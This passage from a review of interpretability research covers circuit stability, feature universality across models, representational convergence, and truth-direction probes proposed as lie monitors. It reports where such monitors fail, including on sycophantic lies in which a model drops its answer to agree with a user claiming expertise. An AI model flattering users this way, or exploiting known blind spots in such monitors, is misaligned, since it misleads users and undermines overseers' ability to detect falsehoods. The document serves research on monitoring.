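The one sizeable exception is in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits found on rarer words got 92% of prompts with common words right, but circuits found on common words got only 72% right on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated some of the tests on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which supports their explanation. Still, using Pythia-1.4B's common-word circuit to predict accuracy on rare words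 would produce a large error.

A failure to find functional differences means little if the method couldn't have detected them. As a positive control, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism. For the copying task, the researchers estimate that it would usually detect a band-specific advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

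These results depend on using a strict test. If a circuit includes one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, the strict test keeps only that edge, whereas a common looser test keeps all 50. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all conditions form an incomplete circuit, but their accuracy was about 97% under the looser test, compared with about 12% under the strict one.

### New samples and new settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that, like an average in an opinion poll, should come with a margin of error. They searched for circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To estimate the sampling error, they used a bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size. They did this 100 times and searched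 for a circuit each time.

The average overlap between these circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for circuits found using entirely new datasets and 0.799 for those found using paraphrased prompts. Bootstrapping probably produced less overlap partly because each sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information than a new dataset of the same size. The 0.561 figure may therefore exaggerate how much circuits would vary if researchers collected new data.

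The instability begins with the edge scores, which vary from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated each edge's exact effect on each prompt and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Selecting a fixed number of edges then turns small changes in the average scores into different circuits, as in the five-edge example.

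Wu's team proposes a better way to estimate the scores. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ equal steps, while an edge's value goes from $a_0$ to $a_K$. If $g_k$ is the gradient at the start of a step, EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, whereas the new method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the edge's value actually changes:

$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

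Suppose the value goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 5. EAP-IG weights the two gradients equally and gives a score of 3. CEAP weights each gradient by the change in its step and gives 1 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4. In tests on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, Wu and colleagues found that CEAP's circuits overlapped from sample to sample about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. So part of the instability comes from the estimation method, and researchers can reduce it by changing the method.

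Even with a better estimator, researchers still have to make choices, such as how to ablate edges outside the circuit. Méloux's team compared seven reasonable combinations of settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the end-year task, two of them produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges, which disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, respectively. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

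The circuits for the indirect-object task also varied widely, but all of them were poor, with only 3 to 12 edges and disagreement with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability among circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is a problem for the search method, but it is only weak evidence about whether a good explanation would be stable.

Mahale varied the settings much more systematically, to see whether two auditors examining the same AI system would report the same explanation. The study covers 15,840 combinations of seven choices, including the scoring method, the type of ablation and the evaluation metric, for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's criteria. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

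Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and the part of the network it mainly occupies. The two most common statements described a large circuit in the early layers (41% of circuits) and a small circuit in the late layers (28%). Even among pairs of circuits of equal size, 27% differed on whether the behaviour was mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The evaluation metric had the largest effect on these statements, and the sample of prompts used in the search had almost none. But fixing the metric only reduced the share of pairs with different statements from 73% to 59%, so auditors would have to agree on several choices at once.

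### Do the different circuits work differently?

Bayat Makou's team concludes that circuits with different edges perform the same computation. Mahale responds to that paper by concluding that their computations differ. The disagreement is based mainly on how often two circuits get the same prompts right. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of copying circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. In Mahale's study they agreed on 60%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015.

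Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from the two circuits' accuracies alone, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose two circuits each get 90% of prompts right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of prompts and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%, but kappa is zero.

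The same calculation largely explains the conflict. In the four larger Pythia models, the copying circuits had average accuracies between 88% and 96%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts, almost exactly what Bayat Makou's team observed. This check is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that kappa could be close to zero for the copying circuits too, so the two sets of results may be much more alike than the conclusions drawn from them.

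Circuit size explains some of the difference in raw agreement. A third of Mahale's circuits have 10 edges, and the smallest ones get about 51% of prompts right, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. Two circuits that are guessing will agree about half the time, whatever their mechanisms are. Agreement rises to 92% for the largest circuits, which are about 95% accurate. But kappa stays below 0.05 at every size, so size can't explain the low kappa.

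Among accurate circuits, a low kappa means that they make their few mistakes on different prompts. The circuits may use different mechanisms, or they may use the same one and corrupted values on the remaining edges occasionally disrupt it in different ways. So Mahale's result doesn't establish that the mechanisms differ, and the high raw agreement between copying circuits doesn't establish that they share a mechanism. Bayat Makou's team has better evidence for its conclusion because it ran transfer tests, and Mahale's study has no equivalent tests.

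Differences in task and method may also contribute. Copying a word from a repeated sequence is simpler than the indirect-object task. Bayat Makou's team kept one search method and one set of rules while changing the words, whereas Mahale changed the rules and used methods from the EAP family. When Bayat Makou's team tried EAP-IG on copying, circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered at most 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, compared with at least 79% for ACDC. The type of ablation also had a large effect. Setting the edges outside the circuit to zero instead of to corrupted values reduced the accuracy of circuits in the three largest models to nearly chance.

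It would be fairly easy to narrow the disagreement by calculating kappa for the 75 copying circuits and running transfer tests on the more accurate of Mahale's circuits. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, but repeating the measurements on another model won't show whether a low kappa reflects different mechanisms.

### Variation within a model as a baseline

Two searches for the copying circuit in Pythia-1.4B have an average overlap of 0.385 when the model is unchanged and only the sampled words differ. If a researcher mapped the circuit, trained the model further, mapped it again and found an overlap of 0.37, that would be little evidence that training had changed the circuit.

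A comparison between models therefore needs several searches in each model, with new prompts each time. The difference between models is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the difference between searches of the same model. Bayat Makou's team calculates that two to five searches per condition are enough to detect gaps as small as those between the frequency bands in its study. In the same study, keeping only the edges that appeared in most searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

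Méloux's team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. This number would be useful to report, but it would be a poor test of whether an explanation is correct. In all five Pythia models, even circuits from the same frequency band had an overlap below 0.8, yet they worked equally well on each other's prompts.

The comparisons of the indirect-object circuit across models differ in how well they meet this standard. He and colleagues tested every pair of heads in the five Stanford models, so an unstable search can't explain why they found a different pair in each, though other wordings might have singled out other pairs. Xu's ranking of head types in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE is more vulnerable because it relies on a single sentence template for this task. Rai's team tested seven pairs of indirect-object variants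 in Llama-3.1-8B and found that only one transferred in both directions, so changing the wording within one model can matter a great deal. Repeating Xu's ablations with several templates would show whether the ranking varies more between the three models than within each.

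## Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features across training runs and models

Researchers can also compare models by the features they represent, without tracing how those features produce a behaviour. This avoids the instability of circuit searches but requires a way to match features across models.

### Matching neurons between training runs

Neurons in different training runs have no common numbering, so researchers match them by what activates them. They run two models on the same text, record every neuron's activation at each token, and pair each neuron in one model with the neuron in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied this method to five training runs of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, using 100 million tokens. The runs at each size differ only in their seeds,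 so neurons should be more likely to recur across them than across models that also differ in other ways.

With thousands of candidates, the best match will have some correlation by luck. Gurnee and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline by multiplying the other model's activations by a random matrix, which turns each neuron into a mixture of all the neurons in its layer. If a neuron matches these mixtures as well as it matches real neurons, the individual neurons in the other model aren't special. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

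$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\right),$$

where $M$ is the set of other runs, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. A neuron whose best matches average 0.80, against 0.25 for the mixtures, has an excess of 0.55. The researchers call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though they grant that no threshold is principled.

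Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium run passed, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, that larger models have fewer universal neurons, but this doesn't fit Pythia-160M very well because it is about the same size as GPT-2 small.

The few universal neurons are usually easy to interpret. The most common kind fires on one word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that fires on the letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to a comma in the previous position, to how far into the text the token is, to negation or plurals, or to a topic such as medicine. Most universal neurons are silent nearly all the time and occasionally fire strongly, as expected of a neuron that detects a single thing.

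Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the output. Some neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. In all five GPT-2 medium runs, neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about halfway through the network, but those that lower them are more common at the very end. Five Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. Claims about which kinds of neuron are common at which depth therefore hold for many more models than claims about any particular neuron.

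High correlation shows only that two neurons are active at the same time, but *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) also reports that ablating universal neurons significantly affected the models' predictions. Most universal neurons persisted between training checkpoints, especially in deeper layers.

Two training runs could represent many of the same properties even if only 1% to 4% of their neurons are universal. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, and the runs might combine the same properties differently. If one run has a neuron for French text and digits, and another has one for French text and legal terms, the correlation between the two neurons could be low even though both respond to French. Researchers therefore try to separate the properties before comparing models.

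### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on one layer's activations. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k .$$

Only the strengths $z_k$ change with the input, not the directions $d_k$ or the offset $b$, and for any given input all but a few strengths are zero. The encoder calculates the strengths from $x$, and the decoder adds up the directions, weighted by their strengths. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct $x$ accurately with few non-zero strengths. They call each direction, together with its strengths, a feature, and describe it by the texts on which it is active.

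Features in a dictionary are numbered arbitrarily, like attention heads in a layer, so feature 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 500 in another. If the dictionaries come from different models, their feature directions can't be compared directly either. The two models' vectors may have different numbers of coordinates, and even if the numbers match, the first coordinate in one model need not mean the same thing as the first in the other.

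Researchers can check whether the method gives repeatable results by training two sparse autoencoders on the same model and comparing their features. They can also compare autoencoders trained on different models to test whether the models share features, but any disagreement may come from the autoencoders instead of the models.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. The researchers paired features across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors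 point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They paired the features once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features by this criterion. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

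These percentages depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the features than for the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Earlier studies used smaller dictionaries of the older type, which helps explain why they found over 90% agreement in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed, so agreement between their features may partly reflect that shared start.

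Some features that appear in only one autoencoder's dictionary are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description predicted well where it was active. The closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might not have learned that the model distinguishes such citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up the activations but is not a complete list of the features the model uses.

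But counting features may exaggerate the disagreement, because it gives a trivial feature the same weight as an important one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Individual unstable features had little effect, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

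Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features can recur even if no single feature does. Two autoencoders can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, just as a map can use north and east as its axes or north-east and south-east. Feature-by-feature matching would count this as disagreement, but a claim that the model represents something within that plane could hold for both autoencoders. A claim about one of the directions would hold only for the autoencoder it came from.

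### Features of different models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features across models as Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons, by the correlation of their activations on the same tokens. *Towards Universality* (2024) uses this kind of matching even between Pythia and Mamba, which have different architectures, and finds each Pythia feature's strongest correlation with any Mamba feature over a million tokens.

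Lan and colleagues then asked whether the matched features have similar relations to one another. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" point in similar directions in one model, they should in the other too. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds linear combinations of the coordinates that make the two sets of directions agree as closely as possible. A score of 1 is perfect agreement. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. A stricter measure, which correlates the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero.

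These scores usually cover only about 20% of the feature pairs. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. This filtering selects features that already seem to have the same meaning, so a score of 0.70 shows that those features are arranged alike, not that 70% of the features are shared. Lan and colleagues claim only that some groups of features recur. For features about emotions in two Pythia models, the score was 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairs. For features about countries in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, it was 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that could have been chance.

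They also found that a set of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Features can therefore be active on much the same text in two models without having a similar geometric arrangement.

A newer approach trains one dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used a common list of features for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate autoencoders did. Its features' activations correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of features that were trained separately and then matched.

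This is useful because a description written for one model can serve the others. It is weaker evidence that the models already had the same features, because training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing each model from the others' features. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these models. When they selected features for each model separately, they still got largely the same ones, so the agreement does not come only from selecting features jointly during measurement.

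Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, started from a fixed list of concepts instead of a learned dictionary, comparing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python and 57 Rust programming constructs. For each construct, Wilam found the neurons that were active on every prompt containing it and calculated the share that stayed inactive when its keyword appeared in another role, such as in a comment. The two models ranked the constructs similarly by this share, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but the share peaked 12 to 13 layers later in Qwen.

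Wilam concludes that models represent the same things in different places. That may be right, but the share seems to depend largely on how ambiguous a keyword is, as Wilam also argues. Differences in ambiguity could therefore produce the same ranking in two models even if they represent the constructs quite differently.

### The same features in rotated coordinates

If two models have the same features in different coordinates, comparing the raw directions will not match them up. Suppose each model has only two features, "the text is in French" and "the text is about law", and stores them as directions in a plane.

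| | French direction | Law direction | Vector for a text with French at 3 and law at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Model B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1, 3) |

Model B's directions are model A's directions rotated by about 53°. Its vector for the text is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1, 3). Someone who applied model A's dictionary to that vector would read French as 1 and law as 3, the reverse of the correct values. Rotating the vector back by 53° gives the correct reading, (3, 1). A rotation leaves every distance and angle unchanged, so the two models are identical by any measure that uses only distances and angles.

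Model A's dictionary can also reconstruct (1, 3) perfectly, as 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), even though its readings of both features are wrong. Accurate reconstruction alone therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the right features.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that in real transformers, separate training runs learn the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. This is plausible for the residual stream, since Elhage and colleagues showed that rotating it needn't change the model's behaviour. It doesn't apply in the same way to MLP neurons, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

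McCann tested the claim on a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that checks whether brackets match, and on nine training runs of Pythia-70M. McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one run to another run's activations, first unchanged and then after the rotation that best aligned the two sets. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The firing correlation measures whether the same feature is active at the same tokens in both runs. The ranges cover different points in each network, excluding the bracket-matching transformer's input layer.

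| Network | Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy | Explained variance | Below 0 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Toy | Firing correlation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Pythia-70M | Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-70M | Firing correlation | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Rotation clearly improves both measures, but the firing correlations in Pythia remain modest. At the best point in the network, about half of the features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the features themselves are the same.

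The high reconstruction scores do not prove that individual features line up. McCann's toy autoencoders also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so a rotation could score highly by lining up only the main directions of variation.

The decoder directions of separately trained Pythia autoencoders had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation, which is also difficult to explain on McCann's account. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave almost no resemblance between them. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and kept much of their original geometry, as could have happened in Gemma Scope, but McCann doesn't report whether they did.

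McCann also says that steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, will transfer between runs after rotation. The Pythia experiments show only that they transfer badly without rotation. There is therefore good evidence that a rotation aligns much of the activity in two runs of a small model, but weaker evidence that it translates each feature or intervention from one run to the other.

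### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim about how networks arrange inputs. As vision and language models get larger, the two kinds of model become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar. For example, two photographs that are close together in a vision model tend to have captions that are close together in a language model. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

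Their main measure, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains, is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each of $n$ inputs, it takes the $k$ closest inputs in model A, $N_A(i)$, and in model B, $N_B(i)$, and calculates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If two models agree on two of each input's ten nearest neighbours, the score is 0.2.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that making a model deeper or wider can raise similarity scores by itself. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling how inputs were paired across models. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. The similarity in nearest neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours didn't match across models. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian"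 hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that this correction largely removes the upward trend in some measures, including SVCCA, which Lan and colleagues used. Their result is less vulnerable because they compared it with random pairings. The finding on distances is more of a problem for extending McCann's claim to vision and language models. If the models' representations differed only by a rotation, the distances would match too.

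Agreement between models also depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that neighbour overlap between vision and language models falls as the number of inputs grows. With a thousand photographs, the nearest neighbours of a beagle may be other dogs, but with a million they may be beagles in the same pose, which a caption might not mention. The paper finds that vision and language models agree on broad classes nearly as much as two models of the same kind do, but agree less on the ordering within a class.

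The same paper reports that the trend towards better alignment doesn't continue in recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that it does continue if the captions are clean and informative enough. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the captions rather than the models. Both papers report that a vision model and a language model remain less alike than two models of the same kind.

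Size may not be the main cause of convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. It proves that if images and texts depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of that world, the solutions for the two coincide up to a rotation. A text model of this kind with 33 million parameters, trained on the texts of 50 million web images, scored 0.125 on the benchmark that Huh and colleagues used, about the same as Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. When trained on Flickr captions instead, it scored 0.034. Training data and objective can therefore matter far more than size, and we can't safely assume that two models converge just because both are large.

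### Similar geometry and different effects

Suppose models A and B, with their French and law features, represent every text identically apart from the rotation. Model A's next layer uses the French feature to choose the language of the next word. Model B's next layer doesn't use that feature and instead determines the language from the previous few words. Every distance and nearest neighbour still matches, but removing the French feature changes only model A's output. Geometry describes how a model arranges its inputs at one layer, but a feature's causal role also depends on what the later layers do with it. Matching geometry also doesn't show that two models use the same algorithm.

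*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem about meaning, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. A feature that is active for dogs and also for foxes at dusk could represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dog or fox at dusk". The paper argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't determine which it represents, because they capture only which activations occur together. It suggests that researchers should examine how a system uses its representations in a task.

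Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching features have similar effects. The study used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with several autoencoders trained from different seeds on the same layer. Li removed a feature, separately removed its closest match from another autoencoder, and compared the two changes in the model's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

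Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pair passed when Li matched features to an autoencoder with random directions. The following formula, for how much the two features' contributions differ at the layer itself, shows why matching directions aren't enough:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths, and $\rho$ measures whether they are active in the same places. If the directions and overall strengths are identical but $\rho$ is 0.6, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is above the limit of 0.25. Li also made copies of autoencoders in which each feature kept its direction but was active where a different feature had been. No pair passed, even though every direction still matched perfectly.

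Directions can still be useful for screening. A rule requiring a cosine of at least 0.96 between the decoder directions and 0.71 between the encoder directions misclassified at most 3.4% of the pairs in any setting. The decoder threshold is much higher than the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used, so some features they count as shared may have different effects when removed. But Li studied image models, so the right threshold for a language model could be different.

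Both autoencoders in Li's test described the same model, so both changes passed through the same later layers. Two separate models also differ in those layers, which is another reason matching features can have different effects. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) addresses this by comparing directions by their effects. For each word, it finds the direction in a layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word, or an image classifier's tendency to choose the corresponding class. A rotation fitted on some words also approximately aligned the models' directions for other words, even between vision and language models. Putting a rotated word direction into an image generator's text input changed the object in the picture.

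This is better evidence of shared causal roles than nearest-neighbour agreement, because the directions are defined by their effect on the output. But adding a direction can make a model say "dog" even if the model doesn't use that direction to recognise dogs. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to ablate the matched directions in both models on the same inputs and check that the outputs change in the same way.

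## Directions for truth on new inputs and in new models

If a language model's activations differ between true and false statements, a monitor could use the difference to catch the model asserting something false. The monitor would be most useful on statements that nobody has checked and in models that nobody has studied closely, so its value depends on how far it generalises.

### Finding a direction and testing it

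Researchers usually look for the difference with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. They run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record the residual stream vector $x$ at one layer, often at the full stop. The probe scores each statement by $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend a very simple choice,

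$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

the average vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Logistic regression, the more common method, instead adjusts $w$ until it separates the training statements as well as possible.

A linear probe's success on its training statements is almost no evidence that it has found a direction for truth. A vector in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, which is generally enough for a probe to separate a few hundred statements perfectly even if they were labelled at random. The evidence comes from testing the probe on other statements, preferably quite different ones. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", in LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The probes were over 95% accurate at judging whether a Spanish word had the stated English meaning.

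High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, Marks and Tegmark showed the model a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and measured $d$, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They then added the direction to the activations for false statements and calculated

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{shifted}}-d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}}-d_{\text{false}}}.$$

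If $d$ averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.59, the effect is the rise of 1.19 divided by the gap of 1.4, or 0.85. In the 13B model, adding a difference-of-averages direction computed from statements about cities and their negations had this effect on false statements. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97. Directions from logistic regression on the same training data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about as well.

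A large effect doesn't prove that a direction is specific to truth. Marks and Tegmark also took a direction from nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. It classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet adding it had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model. They suggest the effect was large because the true Spanish statements were also much more probable as text.

### The problem of "not"

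*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested an earlier kind of probe, a small neural network, on LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on six other subjects judged 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly. When "not" was inserted into such statements, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

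They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlates with truth in the training data, which could be "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". More training data can rule out some of these alternatives, but researchers can only train on statements whose truth they already know, and such statements tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify.

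Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with two directions instead of one. They approximate a statement's activation as

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for its topic, $\tau$ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence, but $t_P$ reverses when the sentence contains "not".

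A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds $t_G+t_P$. Among negated statements, true and false differ by $2(t_G-t_P)$, so the gap that this probe detects is

$$2\,(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

If the two directions are equally long, the probe can't separate negated statements at all. If $t_P$ is longer, it gets them backwards.

Training on both kinds of sentence can isolate $t_G$. In LLaMA3-8B, a classifier based on this direction was 93.9% accurate on topics absent from its training data, and only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations than on the English originals. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in five other models, from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, with up to 27 billion parameters.

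The pattern also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe always scores the false statement higher. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger's team had used, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers $t_G$ dominated, and the probe worked on negations too.

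This is what the formula predicts as $t_P$ shrinks relative to $t_G$. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern appears at one stage of the model's processing and is not a universal property. Bürger's team chose the layer in each model where true and false statements were furthest apart, so the results from the six models may agree partly because the team examined each model at a similar stage.

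### How performance falls on new tasks

Recent studies have tested probes on data much less like their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). Probes trained on any one kind worked on the others, but the probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports failures when probes trained on one question-answering dataset were tested on another, in eight smaller models.

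The table compares these results with two from Poulis and colleagues, taken at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC when trained on the test task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | City statements: plain, negated or joined by "and" | 0.96 | Close to 1 |
| How many of two cities are in a country | How many of five cities are in a country | 0.57 | 0.82 |
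| TruthfulQA, which contrasts misconceptions with correct answers | Three other question sets | 0.39 to 0.66 | 0.61 to 0.96 |
| Five kinds of true and false statement | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 | Above 0.95 |

Differences in subject matter explain little of this. Sums have nothing to do with cities, yet that probe transfers almost perfectly, while a probe fails when the number of cities goes from two to five, even though the model needs the same sort of facts. Poulis and colleagues think the number of intermediate results the model has to track limits transfer, but they can't rule out sentence length, which grows with the number of steps.

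Probes sometimes do better when their training data is less similar to the test data. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

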